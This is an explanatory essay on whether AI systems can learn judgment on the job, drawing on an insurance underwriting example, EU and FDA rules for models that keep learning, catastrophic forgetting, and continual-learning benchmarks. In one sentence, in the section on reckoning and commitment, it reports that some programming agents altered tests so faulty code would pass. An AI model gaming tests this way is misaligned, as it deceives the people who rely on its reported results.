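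The first prediction is already weaker, because OpenAI's deep research tool, released in 2025, often asks users clarifying questions before it starts a long search. Birhane and McGann could reply that a developer trained it to ask and that it does not care about the answer. That may be true, but an assistant that asks whether the workshop's sprinklers work will make a better recommendation whatever its reason for asking. The prediction about new words has the same weakness, because developers could train a model to coin words, and the objection would then be that the model had no reason of its own to do so.

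Birhane and McGann's claim about precarity does not depend on either prediction. They write that a model feels no guilt or accountability for what it produces, and that ChatGPT risks nothing when it generates text. If the assistant recommends cover for a workshop that burns down, the insurer pays the claim and the senior underwriter may lose her job.

### Reckoning and commitment

Smith made commitment part of the definition of judgment. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he called what computers do reckoning, a kind of calculation that includes the pattern recognition of modern AI. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) quotes his description of judgment as thinking that is "reliable, just, and committed". Someone with judgment is committed to the world itself, and so cares whether a description is true of the thing it describes and gives up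 the description if it is false.

Suppose an application states that the workshop has sprinklers throughout, but a photograph shows timber stacked to the ceiling and blocking them. Besides comparing the two documents, the senior underwriter asks what would happen in a fire, and she may decide that the form's question about sprinklers was the wrong one to ask. Smith argued that the AI methods of his time, however powerful, were not leading to systems that could do this, though he did not argue that only human beings ever could. A system limited to reckoning can be expected to make mistakes when its categories no longer fit the situation.

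Programming agents provide mixed evidence. They can run their code and, when it fails, abandon their first explanation of the fault, which looks much like testing a description against the world and accepting the result. But some have altered a test so that faulty code would pass, as a system would if it sought a good score and did not care whether the software worked. People do this too, so it does not cleanly separate machines from human beings.

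The best reply to Smith is that a system can check its beliefs against the world without caring about the world. An insurer could require the assistant to compare every form with the photographs and request an inspection when they conflict. A defender of Smith could answer that this is still only reckoning. But if the checks worked well enough, the assistant's decisions would no longer show the difference, and the insurer could not use Smith's distinction to predict which cases the assistant would get wrong. The distinction would still matter to whether the assistant could take responsibility for its decisions.

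### Deciding well and answering for the decision

Rousse, a philosopher, and Scapini, who works at an AI company, discuss responsibility using the case of "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data program she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT, but it did not work. She then asked ChatGPT to teach her the steps, and checked every result against her Excel reports and the company's accounts. She found through these checks that it had given figures for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days. She also got help from other professionals in a WhatsApp group, including a financial controller in Mexico City who showed her how to structure the data.

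Maya could not have written the code, but after fifteen years of restaurant accounting she could tell whether the figures were right and vouch for them. Rousse and Scapini compare vouching for work to making a promise. Whoever delivers the work promises that it will do what was agreed, that they will repair it if it does not, and that they will listen and make amends if the failure was their fault. Maya's case comes from a consulting project that Rousse or Scapini led. They did not measure the quality of her report, so the case illustrates their idea of responsibility but does not test it.

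Rousse and Scapini concede that whether AI will ever handle such relationships convincingly is an empirical question, but they argue that people should keep the responsibility anyway. If a restaurant owner thinks her premium is unfair, she needs to reach someone who can understand the complaint, change the decision and apologise. They quote Hannah Arendt's description of a fully developed bureaucracy, in which "there is nobody left with whom one can argue".

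This argument would apply even to an AI system that always decided well, so good performance cannot refute it. By contrast, the claim that AI cannot make good decisions in context is a prediction, and each kind of decision a system learns to make well counts against it. The performance of models and agents in 2025 and 2026 has already refuted the most sweeping versions of this claim, though their scores on tests of professional work are consistent with narrower ones.

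Even the claim that a machine cannot answer for its conduct has limits. A company has no feelings or body, yet it can answer for its conduct by paying compensation, losing a licence or dismissing a manager. A legislature could perhaps make an AI system answerable in this thin sense by requiring it to hold funds of its own. In current practice, however, the company that uses the system is generally held responsible. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

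Keeping people answerable also doesn't require a person to make every decision. Insurers already answer for car policies that they price largely with software. But the person who answers for a decision has to know enough to explain and correct it. Maya could vouch for the revenue figures, but probably not for the security of the code behind them. Rousse and Scapini worry that AI is removing the junior jobs in which people gain this knowledge. Beane had a similar fear about surgery.

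An AI system could still take part in a practice as a learner, because a learner works under someone who is responsible for the result. It would differ from a human learner once it was good enough to work alone. When a senior underwriter lets a junior colleague renew policies unsupervised, the junior takes on some of the responsibility, but if she lets an AI system do it, all of the responsibility stays with her and the insurer.

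## The case for keeping deployed models fixed or changing them only in approved steps

If the senior underwriter and her insurer answer for an AI assistant's decisions, they need good evidence of how it will decide. Most of that evidence comes from tests, which apply only to the system as it was when tested. If it keeps learning afterward, it becomes a system nobody has tested. Regulators in Europe and the United States therefore generally expect a company to keep a high-risk system fixed, or to change it only in planned and tested ways. This position is compatible with the view that AI can learn judgment at work, because it concerns when the learning should take effect.

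### Evidence about one version

Roy and Singh reset their underwriting system after every test case, so its 96% agreement with underwriters is the result for a single version of the system. If the system had kept notes as it went, the figure would have been an average over up to 500 different versions, and an insurer would be buying the next version, which had not been tested.

Medical regulators reason similarly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that an algorithm that keeps learning could come to differ from the version the FDA reviewed.

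A single update can make earlier test results useless. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI agent that ran statistical tests and was supposed to report a false positive at most 10% of the time. Its false positive rate on one benchmark was 8.2% when it used the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5, and 78% when it used the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. An insurer therefore can't assume that old test results still hold after an update. But replacing the whole model is a much bigger change than learning from a week of corrections, so the example does not show that ordinary learning is this dangerous.

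### Notes and local copies

Freezing the weights is not enough to keep a system fixed. In *Continual Learning Exam*, an insurer tests the weights together with whatever the system has stored outside them. Sun and colleagues likewise treat a change to the model, its prompts or its tools as creating a new version.

One note can alter many decisions. Suppose the software saves the remark "no sprinkler clause needed if flammable liquids are in a cabinet" and retrieves it for every application that mentions such liquids. The assistant might then drop the clause for a restaurant that keeps spirits in a kitchen cupboard. Notes that are harmless separately can also cause errors together. One might waive the clause for approved cabinets, while another, written for theft cover, counts any locked steel cupboard as a cabinet. A reviewer could approve each note without noticing that together they waive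 the clause for any locked steel cupboard.

Sun and colleagues give a statistical example of the same problem. Two tests of whether two drug products are equivalent each give a false positive about 5% of the time. An analyst who tries the second test whenever the first fails to show equivalence raises the false-positive rate to 5.87%. Still, a system's notes may need a lighter check than new weights, because a supervisor can read and delete the notes.

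Local learning multiplies the number of versions. If 500 offices each run a copy that keeps its own notes, the insurer soon has 500 assistants to test. Suppose each office makes one update, and there is a 1% chance that the update is harmful and still passes its check. If the offices are independent, the probability that at least one of them ends up with a harmful update is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

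and the expected number is five. Sun and colleagues use the same kind of formula for one system that goes through many updates. In both cases, a check that is good enough for one update is too weak for hundreds.

Letting copies of an assistant diverge also makes it harder to learn from their use. If all 500 offices run the same assistant, an oily-rag fire at any of them is evidence about that assistant. Once the copies differ, the evidence about each comes mainly from its own office, where such a fire may not happen for decades. Local copies are safer in one respect, because a bad note harms only one office's customers, while a bad shared update reaches all 500 offices.

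### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that assesses risks or sets prices for people's life and health insurance. Commercial property insurance is not on the list, so these duties would not cover the assistant that dealt with the furniture workshop, though they would cover a similar assistant for life insurance.

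Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A life insurance assistant that overcharged roofers could fall into the same loop as the underwriter who distrusted restaurants under new ownership.

The EU AI Act does not ban learning after release. Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For insurance systems, the provider, usually the developer, does this assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the system. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance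 or alters the system's intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), changes that result from learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could state, for instance, that it will retrain the assistant every quarter on reviewed cases and keep its accuracy above a certain level. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. A promise that the system "will improve with experience" would presumably be too vague, but no provider can list in advance everything the system will learn.

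The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15(4), do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need outside safety checks under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

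Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even ones they tested poorly.

### Change plans for medical devices

The United States leaves such decisions to the agency responsible for each sector, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains. The FDA has gone furthest. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

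The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts:

| Part of the plan | What it should contain | What an insurer's equivalent might say |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often changes will happen, whether software makes them automatically, and whether all copies change alike | Retrain every quarter on reviewed corrections, with the same update for every office |
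| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, and carry out the update | Keep test cases out of training, allow no breach of a basic guideline, and tell underwriters what has changed |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Fewer needless clauses, but some risk of waiving necessary ones, so test similar cases that still need the clause |

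The FDA wants a manufacturer's plan to cover a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might retrain the model on new data to make it more accurate, enable the device to accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt it to a subgroup of its existing patients. The device's intended use must stay the same. If copies in different hospitals will change in different ways, the plan should state which local conditions justify this. A manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation for a significant change outside the plan, and the FDA can take legal action if the manufacturer goes ahead without one.

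The guidance allows automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them. But in late 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. In October 2026, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, in *AEGIS*, still described AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation.

Few manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reported that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024, including 15 for radiology, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024, which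 is hard to reconcile with the 28 from 2024 alone, but all three counts show that plans are uncommon.

One manufacturer has used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out, and do no worse than the old version in each subgroup of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and test data.

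These conditions suit a task with a checkable answer. An insurer could plan to retrain its assistant on corrections, but it could not know in advance what the assistant would learn from them. The assistant's safety would therefore depend heavily on the tests the insurer ran after retraining.

### An approved update to the underwriting assistant

Suppose the insurer voluntarily adopts a similar plan. The assistant runs unchanged for three months while the software logs each application, the assistant's recommendation, the underwriter's edit and any reason she gives.

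Staff then screen the log, because some edits are favours to brokers or mistakes made in a hurry. They might keep 40 deletions of the sprinkler clause where an approved cabinet is noted, query nine with no stated reason, and discard two that breached a basic guideline. They also look for decisions that merely repeat the assistant's own drafts, because these would contaminate the training data.

Engineers use the remaining corrections to train a candidate, a copy of the model that will replace the current version only if it passes its tests. They could instead leave the weights unchanged and give the assistant a note about cabinets, but the assistant with that note would also have to pass the tests before replacing the current version.

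The tests include old and new cases, none of which the engineers used in training. Old cases show whether the candidate can still do what it did before, such as decline timber-framed restaurants without sprinklers. New cases show whether it has learned when a cabinet makes the clause unnecessary. The new cases should include some where the clause is still needed, such as a workshop that owns an approved cabinet but leaves its varnish out all day.

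If the insurer uses another language model to mark the answers, somebody also has to check the marking. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that FDA guidance sets no accuracy threshold for such AI judges. It proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any planned update that an AI judge has selected.

The insurer should compare the candidate with a fixed reference as well as with the current version. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten approved updates could lose ten points. Afdideh and colleagues built a fixed reference into AEGIS, a procedure for deciding whether to release a retrained medical model, and tried it on software that predicts sepsis. The first version detected 72.3% of sepsis cases. A later candidate, trained partly on data from another hospital, detected 70.2%. This was above the 66% threshold,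 but the drop of 2.1 points from the first version exceeded the 1.5 points allowed, so AEGIS referred the candidate to clinicians. The researchers staged this case to check the procedure, and their thresholds were illustrative.

Reusing the same test cases every quarter causes another problem, because engineers gradually learn what passes. In an extreme example from Sun and colleagues, an update copies a sound method's answers on every stored case and gives a false positive on all new ones. They propose testing each candidate on newly simulated cases and demanding stronger evidence each time. Let δ be the acceptable risk of ever releasing a version with too high an error rate. Apart from a small reserve, update number r may use up only

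δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²)

of that risk. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to δ however many updates follow. If δ is 0.5%, the first update gets about 0.3% and the tenth about 0.003%.

Sun and colleagues tried this on two data-analysis agents whose false-positive rates were supposed to stay at or below 5%. In each trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten successive updates. The agents' false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without the method, but neither exceeded 4.5% with it. Under the method, the agents' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of what the best valid updates would have given them.

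The guarantee covers only situations that someone has thought to simulate and where the right answer is known. An insurer could simulate applications that breach its basic guidelines, but hard cases would be more difficult to simulate because experienced underwriters may disagree about the answer.

A candidate model that passes goes first to two or three underwriters, who check everything it recommends. If they find no serious mistake in 300 typical applications, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 1%. This assumes the underwriters keep checking carefully, which people often stop doing when a system is usually right.

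The insurer also keeps the previous version so it can switch back, which engineers call rollback. It has to keep the weights, notes and settings together, because old weights with new notes would be another untested combination. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for governing clinical AI, uses a register with a change log and a way to restore earlier versions.

Rolling back a model does not cancel policies the insurer has issued on the faulty version's advice. The earlier version may also have become unsafe. In one of the staged AEGIS cases, both the candidate and the released model failed on the same corrupted data, leaving no safe version to use.

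### The cost of waiting

Under this procedure, the senior underwriter might have to delete the same unnecessary clause for three months or more, whereas Weber and Taneja's design could use her correction within hours. The delay is mostly a nuisance while she checks every recommendation, but it does more harm once the assistant works alone, particularly if conditions change and its advice becomes wrong.

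*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European device law, describes how changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement gradually make a fixed model less accurate. Sometimes the change is sudden. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital had to turn off a sepsis alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising false alarms.

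Studies that test models on later data show slower decline. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk as well as before, but they overestimated the risk, and for some the error grew over time. Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and found that quality declined over time in 91% of cases. Both studies used historical data and models much simpler than today's language models, so they give little idea of how fast an underwriting assistant would get worse.

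It is also unclear how many medical devices in use have become less accurate. Afdideh and colleagues note that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because this is not a reportable event. Their monitoring method compares incoming data with earlier data. With batches of at least 500 patients, it always detected when data came from a different hospital and raised no false alarms. But it detects only changes in the inputs. A similar monitor in an insurance office could detect that more restaurants mention e-bikes, but not that the same description now implies a higher risk of fire.

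Supporters of approved steps can reply that a stale model needs faster updates, but that those updates still need checking. A sepsis model that retrained itself freely in April 2020 would have learned from very unusual patients. Some staleness is also easy to fix. Engineers could have corrected much of the kidney models' overestimation by rescaling the predictions, and an insurer can add new facts to a document that the assistant reads. Both fixes create a new version, but it is simpler to test than a retrained model.

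An insurer could also treat updates differently according to their risk. It might immediately apply a note that only makes the assistant more cautious, for example by having it refer every restaurant that stores e-bikes to the senior underwriter. It would first test any note that lets the assistant waive a clause. Too many cautious notes would send most of the work back to the senior underwriter, so even these need periodic review.

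Approved steps work least well for changes that nobody foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a plan covers only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices with fixed models. An insurer that wrote its plan before e-bikes became common would probably not have mentioned their batteries. Until a new version passes its tests, the insurer's underwriters can handle applications involving e-bikes themselves, so that the assistant does only work it has been tested on.

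## Whether current AI systems learn from experience at work

An insurer's procedure for approving updates is worthwhile only if the assistant learns something between updates. In benchmarks published in 2026, current systems improved over a series of related tasks. The gains were modest and varied widely by type of task, and sometimes a system worked faster without getting better results. The tested systems had frozen weights and kept their experience as transcripts, notes or files.

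### How a system stores a correction

The simplest method is to keep the correction in the text the model reads. The software adds the senior underwriter's remark about the approved cabinet to the transcript, then sends the whole transcript to the model with the next application. As the model writes each word, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to relevant earlier passages, so her remark can affect the recommendation for a joinery with a similar cabinet. Once the transcript is too long for the model's context, the software has to cut or summarise it.

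External memory keeps a selection instead. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested three designs. In the first, the model updates a notepad at every step, and the software gives it those notes at the next step. The second, Mem0, extracts short statements from each step and later retrieves the ten most relevant. The third, ACE (agentic context engineering), maintains a playbook of lessons. The model attempts a task, reviews what helped or went wrong, and adds a lesson to the playbook or edits an existing one. ACE changes individual entries because a model that keeps rewriting a whole document tends to lose detail, as Patel found with Claude Code's summaries.

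Someone has to maintain such notes. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI software agents, cites the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders wrote down experts' judgment as explicit rules. The rules became inconsistent, interacted unpredictably and were hard to maintain. The paper recommends storing each lesson with its evidence, its scope, an owner and a test of whether it still works. A good test for the note about cabinets would be a workshop that owns a cabinet but keeps its varnish on an open shelf.

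To store the correction in the weights, engineers turn it into a training example, with the application as the input and the corrected recommendation as the desired output. Training software measures how far the model is from producing that output. This quantity is the loss, L, and the software moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η × (slope of L at θₙ)

The Greek letter η (eta) sets the size of the step.

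### Why new lessons can damage old ones

The same weights serve many kinds of case, so a step that fixes one answer can spoil others. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how. It scores how strongly to recommend the sprinkler clause, where 1 means keep it and 0 means drop it:

score = a × (1 if there are flammable liquids) + b × (1 if there is an approved cabinet)

At first a is 1 and b is 0, so the model recommends the clause for every workshop with varnish. Engineers then train it on the corrected case until varnish in a cabinet scores 0. Both weights affect that score equally, so training lowers each by 0.5, to a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. This fixes the cabinet case, but it also lowers the score for varnish on an open shelf from 1 to 0.5, although nobody had corrected that case.

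Severe damage of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers call the ability to learn new lessons plasticity and the ability to keep old ones stability, and improving one tends to weaken the other. If training had stopped halfway, with a = 0.75 and b = −0.25, the open shelf would have scored a safer 0.75, but the cabinet case would have been only half learned. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) notes a similar trade-off in real models too: LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, learns less than ordinary fine-tuning but also forgets less.

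Replay avoids part of the trade-off by mixing old examples with new ones. If the toy model trains on the open shelf as well as the cabinet, it settles at a = 1 and b = −1 and gets both right. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), a study of models that manage computing resources, describes a version that stores at most m examples from each earlier stage of training, so it replays at most m(k − 1) examples at stage k. An insurer that kept 20 cases a quarter would replay at most 220 in the twelfth quarter. This takes little storage and computation, but it protects only the abilities that the stored cases exercise.

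Newer methods are meant to limit how much of the model an update changes. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues used a model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any one word. Their method trains only the slots that the model uses heavily for a new fact but seldom for ordinary text. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with ordinary fine-tuning.

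In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) describes a version in which one copy of the model reads a demonstration, such as the senior underwriter's corrected recommendation, and another copy attempts the case without it. Training moves the second copy towards the words that the first copy rates as likely, so the second learns to respond as if it had read the demonstration. Because the second copy trains on its own attempts rather than on somebody else's text, the training disturbs its other abilities less.

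Some models write their own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues gave a model a passage and had it write out implications to train on. They rewarded the model when training on this material improved its answers to questions about the passage, so it learned to write more useful material. It still lost some of what it had learned from earlier passages as the updates accumulated. In 2026, Google researchers proposed a method they called sleep, in which the model periodically moves what it has recently picked up in context into longer-lasting weights, then practises on examples it has generated itself.

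The idea of sleep resembles a theory of human memory in which people learn quickly from single episodes and slowly consolidate the general lesson. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deployed language models, draws on this theory to argue that continual learning covers several processes that happen on different timescales, and that some of them should not be done by changing the weights. Weber and Taneja's two-speed design follows the same reasoning. Weight updates can also weaken a model's safety training, which is another reason to make fewer of them.

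A common measure of forgetting compares a model's score on a task just after training on it with its score on the same task later, and it can miss losses that occur before the first score. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, updated software that plans a self-driving car's movements as new driving logs arrived. Over 12 runs with one planner, the updated versions drove worse than the deployed version as soon as they had trained on a group of logs, and they stayed worse. The common measure showed no detectable change. Comparing the updated versions with the deployed one revealed the loss, which supports the fixed reference that Afdideh and colleagues recommend for medical models. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, similarly found that successive improvements to an AI agent added up only when the procedure for making them guarded against breaking what already worked.

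### Continual Learning Bench

A test of learning has to separate what a system learned on the job from what it could already do. Asawa and colleagues released a benchmark for this purpose in June 2026, with 301 cases in six domains. The cases within a domain share hidden patterns that a system can discover only by working through the cases. Two or three experts checked each domain for realism.

In the database domain, for example, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of Amazon product reviews. The columns have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of those queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores 0. After question 20 the database changes, so some of what the system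 found earlier is out of date.

Each system does the work twice, once keeping its experience from case to case and once starting every case afresh. If r₁ is its average reward with experience, r₀ its average reward without, and r* the maximum, then

normalised gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r* − r₀)

In the database domain, Claude Code running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.5513 with experience and 0.2050 without, and the maximum is 1. Its normalised gain was therefore

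(0.5513 − 0.2050) / (1 − 0.2050) ≈ 43.6%

so experience gave it a little under half of the improvement that was theoretically available.

The best system overall, which kept the full history in the context of Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average normalised gain of 25.4%. The last column below shows the formula applied to that system's rewards in each domain.

| Domain | The work | What a system could learn | Normalised gain |
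|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Fix 19 bugs in two open-source projects | Where the relevant code is and how to test it | 22.6% |
| Signal processing | Report occupied radio channels after each of 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24.0% |
| Disease forecasting | Estimate survival 20 times, using five studies of a fictional disease | Which traits predict survival across the studies | 6.9% |
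| Database querying | Answer 40 questions | What the columns mean | 25.3% |
| Poker | Play 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 2.8% |
| Sales forecasting | Make 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | How demand grows for each type of product | 70.9% |

Sales forecasting accounts for much of the average. The other five domains average 16.3%, and the gains in poker and disease forecasting are too small to distinguish from zero. The formula also makes a score of 100% impossible in some domains. A perfect database score, for example, would require answering even the first question without looking at the database.

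Most of the purpose-built memory systems did worse than keeping the full history:

| How the system kept its experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | – | – |
| ACE | 8.6% | – | – |
| The developer's own coding agent | 14.6% | 23.9% | – |

With GPT-5.4, ACE cost more than three times as much to run as the full history and gained less than half as much. Mem0 matched the full history, however, and the notepad may have helped Gemini slightly. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, quotes Asawa's suggestion that the designers of many memory systems had no clear measure to optimise. The benchmark also favours the full history because no domain has more than 120 cases. In an office, an underwriting assistant's history would soon outgrow its context window.

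The notepad results show that a record of experience can hurt performance. In sales forecasting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more from a notepad than from the full history. In poker, it won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) with the notepad and 317 when it started every hand afresh. This is probably because the growth rates behind the sales figures stay the same, while the poker opponents change every few dozen hands, so notes about one opponent mislead the model against the next. A note about a lenient broker could mislead it in the same way after the broker's firm got a new owner.

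Asawa and colleagues also report that systems commonly held on to wrong early beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, though they do not say how often. Their detailed examples show other faults. In one, a system forecasting sales of a bed frame in New York treated a single overall score as evidence that its forecasts were too high, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it switched to forecasting growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. In another, a system had notes on patient traits from earlier disease studies. When a new study did not record those traits, the system did not use the notes and gave the same survival estimates for 28 different groups of patients.

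The benchmark separates how well each system retains what it learned from how well it adapts by splitting its gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first case after conditions change, when the system has only earlier experience to draw on, and plasticity is the gain on the cases that follow. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. An assistant like that would get better at workshops over a month of workshops, but little of that improvement would carry over to its first bakery.

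None of the systems changed its weights, so the benchmark does not test the methods meant to prevent forgetting. The tested models are also no longer the strongest. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists 12 systems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history is still first. Snorkel AI reports elsewhere that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable outperformed the Opus and Sonnet models on the benchmark. That alone does not show that Fable learns more from experience, because a more capable model earns a higher reward even if it learns nothing.

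### Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task is a sequence of five assignments, and a system must pass each one to reach the next. In one task, a chip engineer's assistant first lists which bug fixes in a newer processor design affect the company's chips. It then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers.

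A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. A system that got each item right 98% of the time, independently, would pass only 58% of assignments of average length. The grading also adds some noise, because the AI grader disagreed with human graders on about 3% of items in a validation sample, and one wrong mark can fail an assignment.

Seventeen combinations of model and surrounding software took the exam twice. In the first trial, they had one attempt at each assignment. In the second, a system that failed was told which category of the checklist it had failed and could revise its work once. The models' weights stayed frozen, but the systems could carry notes and saved procedures from one assignment to the next. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.17% of the 600 assignments in the first trial and 47.67% in the second.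 Sixteen of the seventeen improved, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points.

That gain is weak evidence of learning. As the *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges, the second trial adds both feedback and an extra attempt. A junior underwriter who corrects a form after hearing that the fire section is wrong has used the feedback, but may make the same mistake next week. Some systems would also pass on a second try without feedback, just by producing a different answer. To find out what retained experience contributes, the researchers would have to run the same system with its memory cleared before each task and everything else unchanged. They describe such a comparison but do not report one.

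Pass rates at successive levels might seem to offer a way round the problem. The results for Claude Opus 5 in the second trial were:

| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Pass rate among those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

Across all the systems, the median pass rate rises from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5, even though the checklists get longer. Learning could produce this pattern, but so could selection, because the tasks that suit a system are more likely to survive to the later levels. Suppose a system learns nothing and has a 90% chance of passing each level of half the tasks and a 30% chance of passing each level of the rest. It passes 60% of tasks at level 1. Three quarters of the tasks that survive are from the easier half, so its pass rate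 rises to 75% at level 2 and, by the same reasoning, to 84% at level 3.

The software around the model made a large difference to scores. Six models took the exam with each of two agent programs, and in the second trial they averaged 28% with Hermes-Agent and 17% with OpenClaw. An insurer choosing an assistant would therefore need to test the model and software together, though these averages do not show whether Hermes-Agent learned more or worked better from the start.

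### Faster work without better results

A system cannot benefit from earlier tasks that are unrelated to later ones, so the sequence of tasks affects what a test can reveal. Shu and colleagues criticise earlier tests for stringing tasks together with little analysis of how they relate. Their 2026 benchmark, *AGENTCL*, uses controlled sequences in coding, research and reasoning to test whether agents can reuse and combine what they have learned.

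*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) tested five AI agents with and without access to their earlier work, a comparison that the exam lacks. The agents worked through sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use from different datasets, with 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, and the other started each problem from nothing.

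Their main measure rewards finding good solutions early. If B is the time allowed and best(t) is the quality of the best solution found by time t, then

U = (1/B) × (area under best(t) from 0 to B)

An agent that finds a solution worth 0.8 after 10 of its 30 minutes and never improves on it scores 0.8 × 20/30 ≈ 0.53. If it takes 20 minutes to find the same solution, it scores 0.27.

All five agents scored higher on this measure when they kept their experience, with gains ranging from 3.0 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. Claude Sonnet 4.6's final solutions also scored 7.6 points higher, but the other four agents finished within one point of their scores without experience. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the experienced agents led by 24 points on average, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2. The agents had mostly learned how to get started by reusing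 code and familiar procedures.

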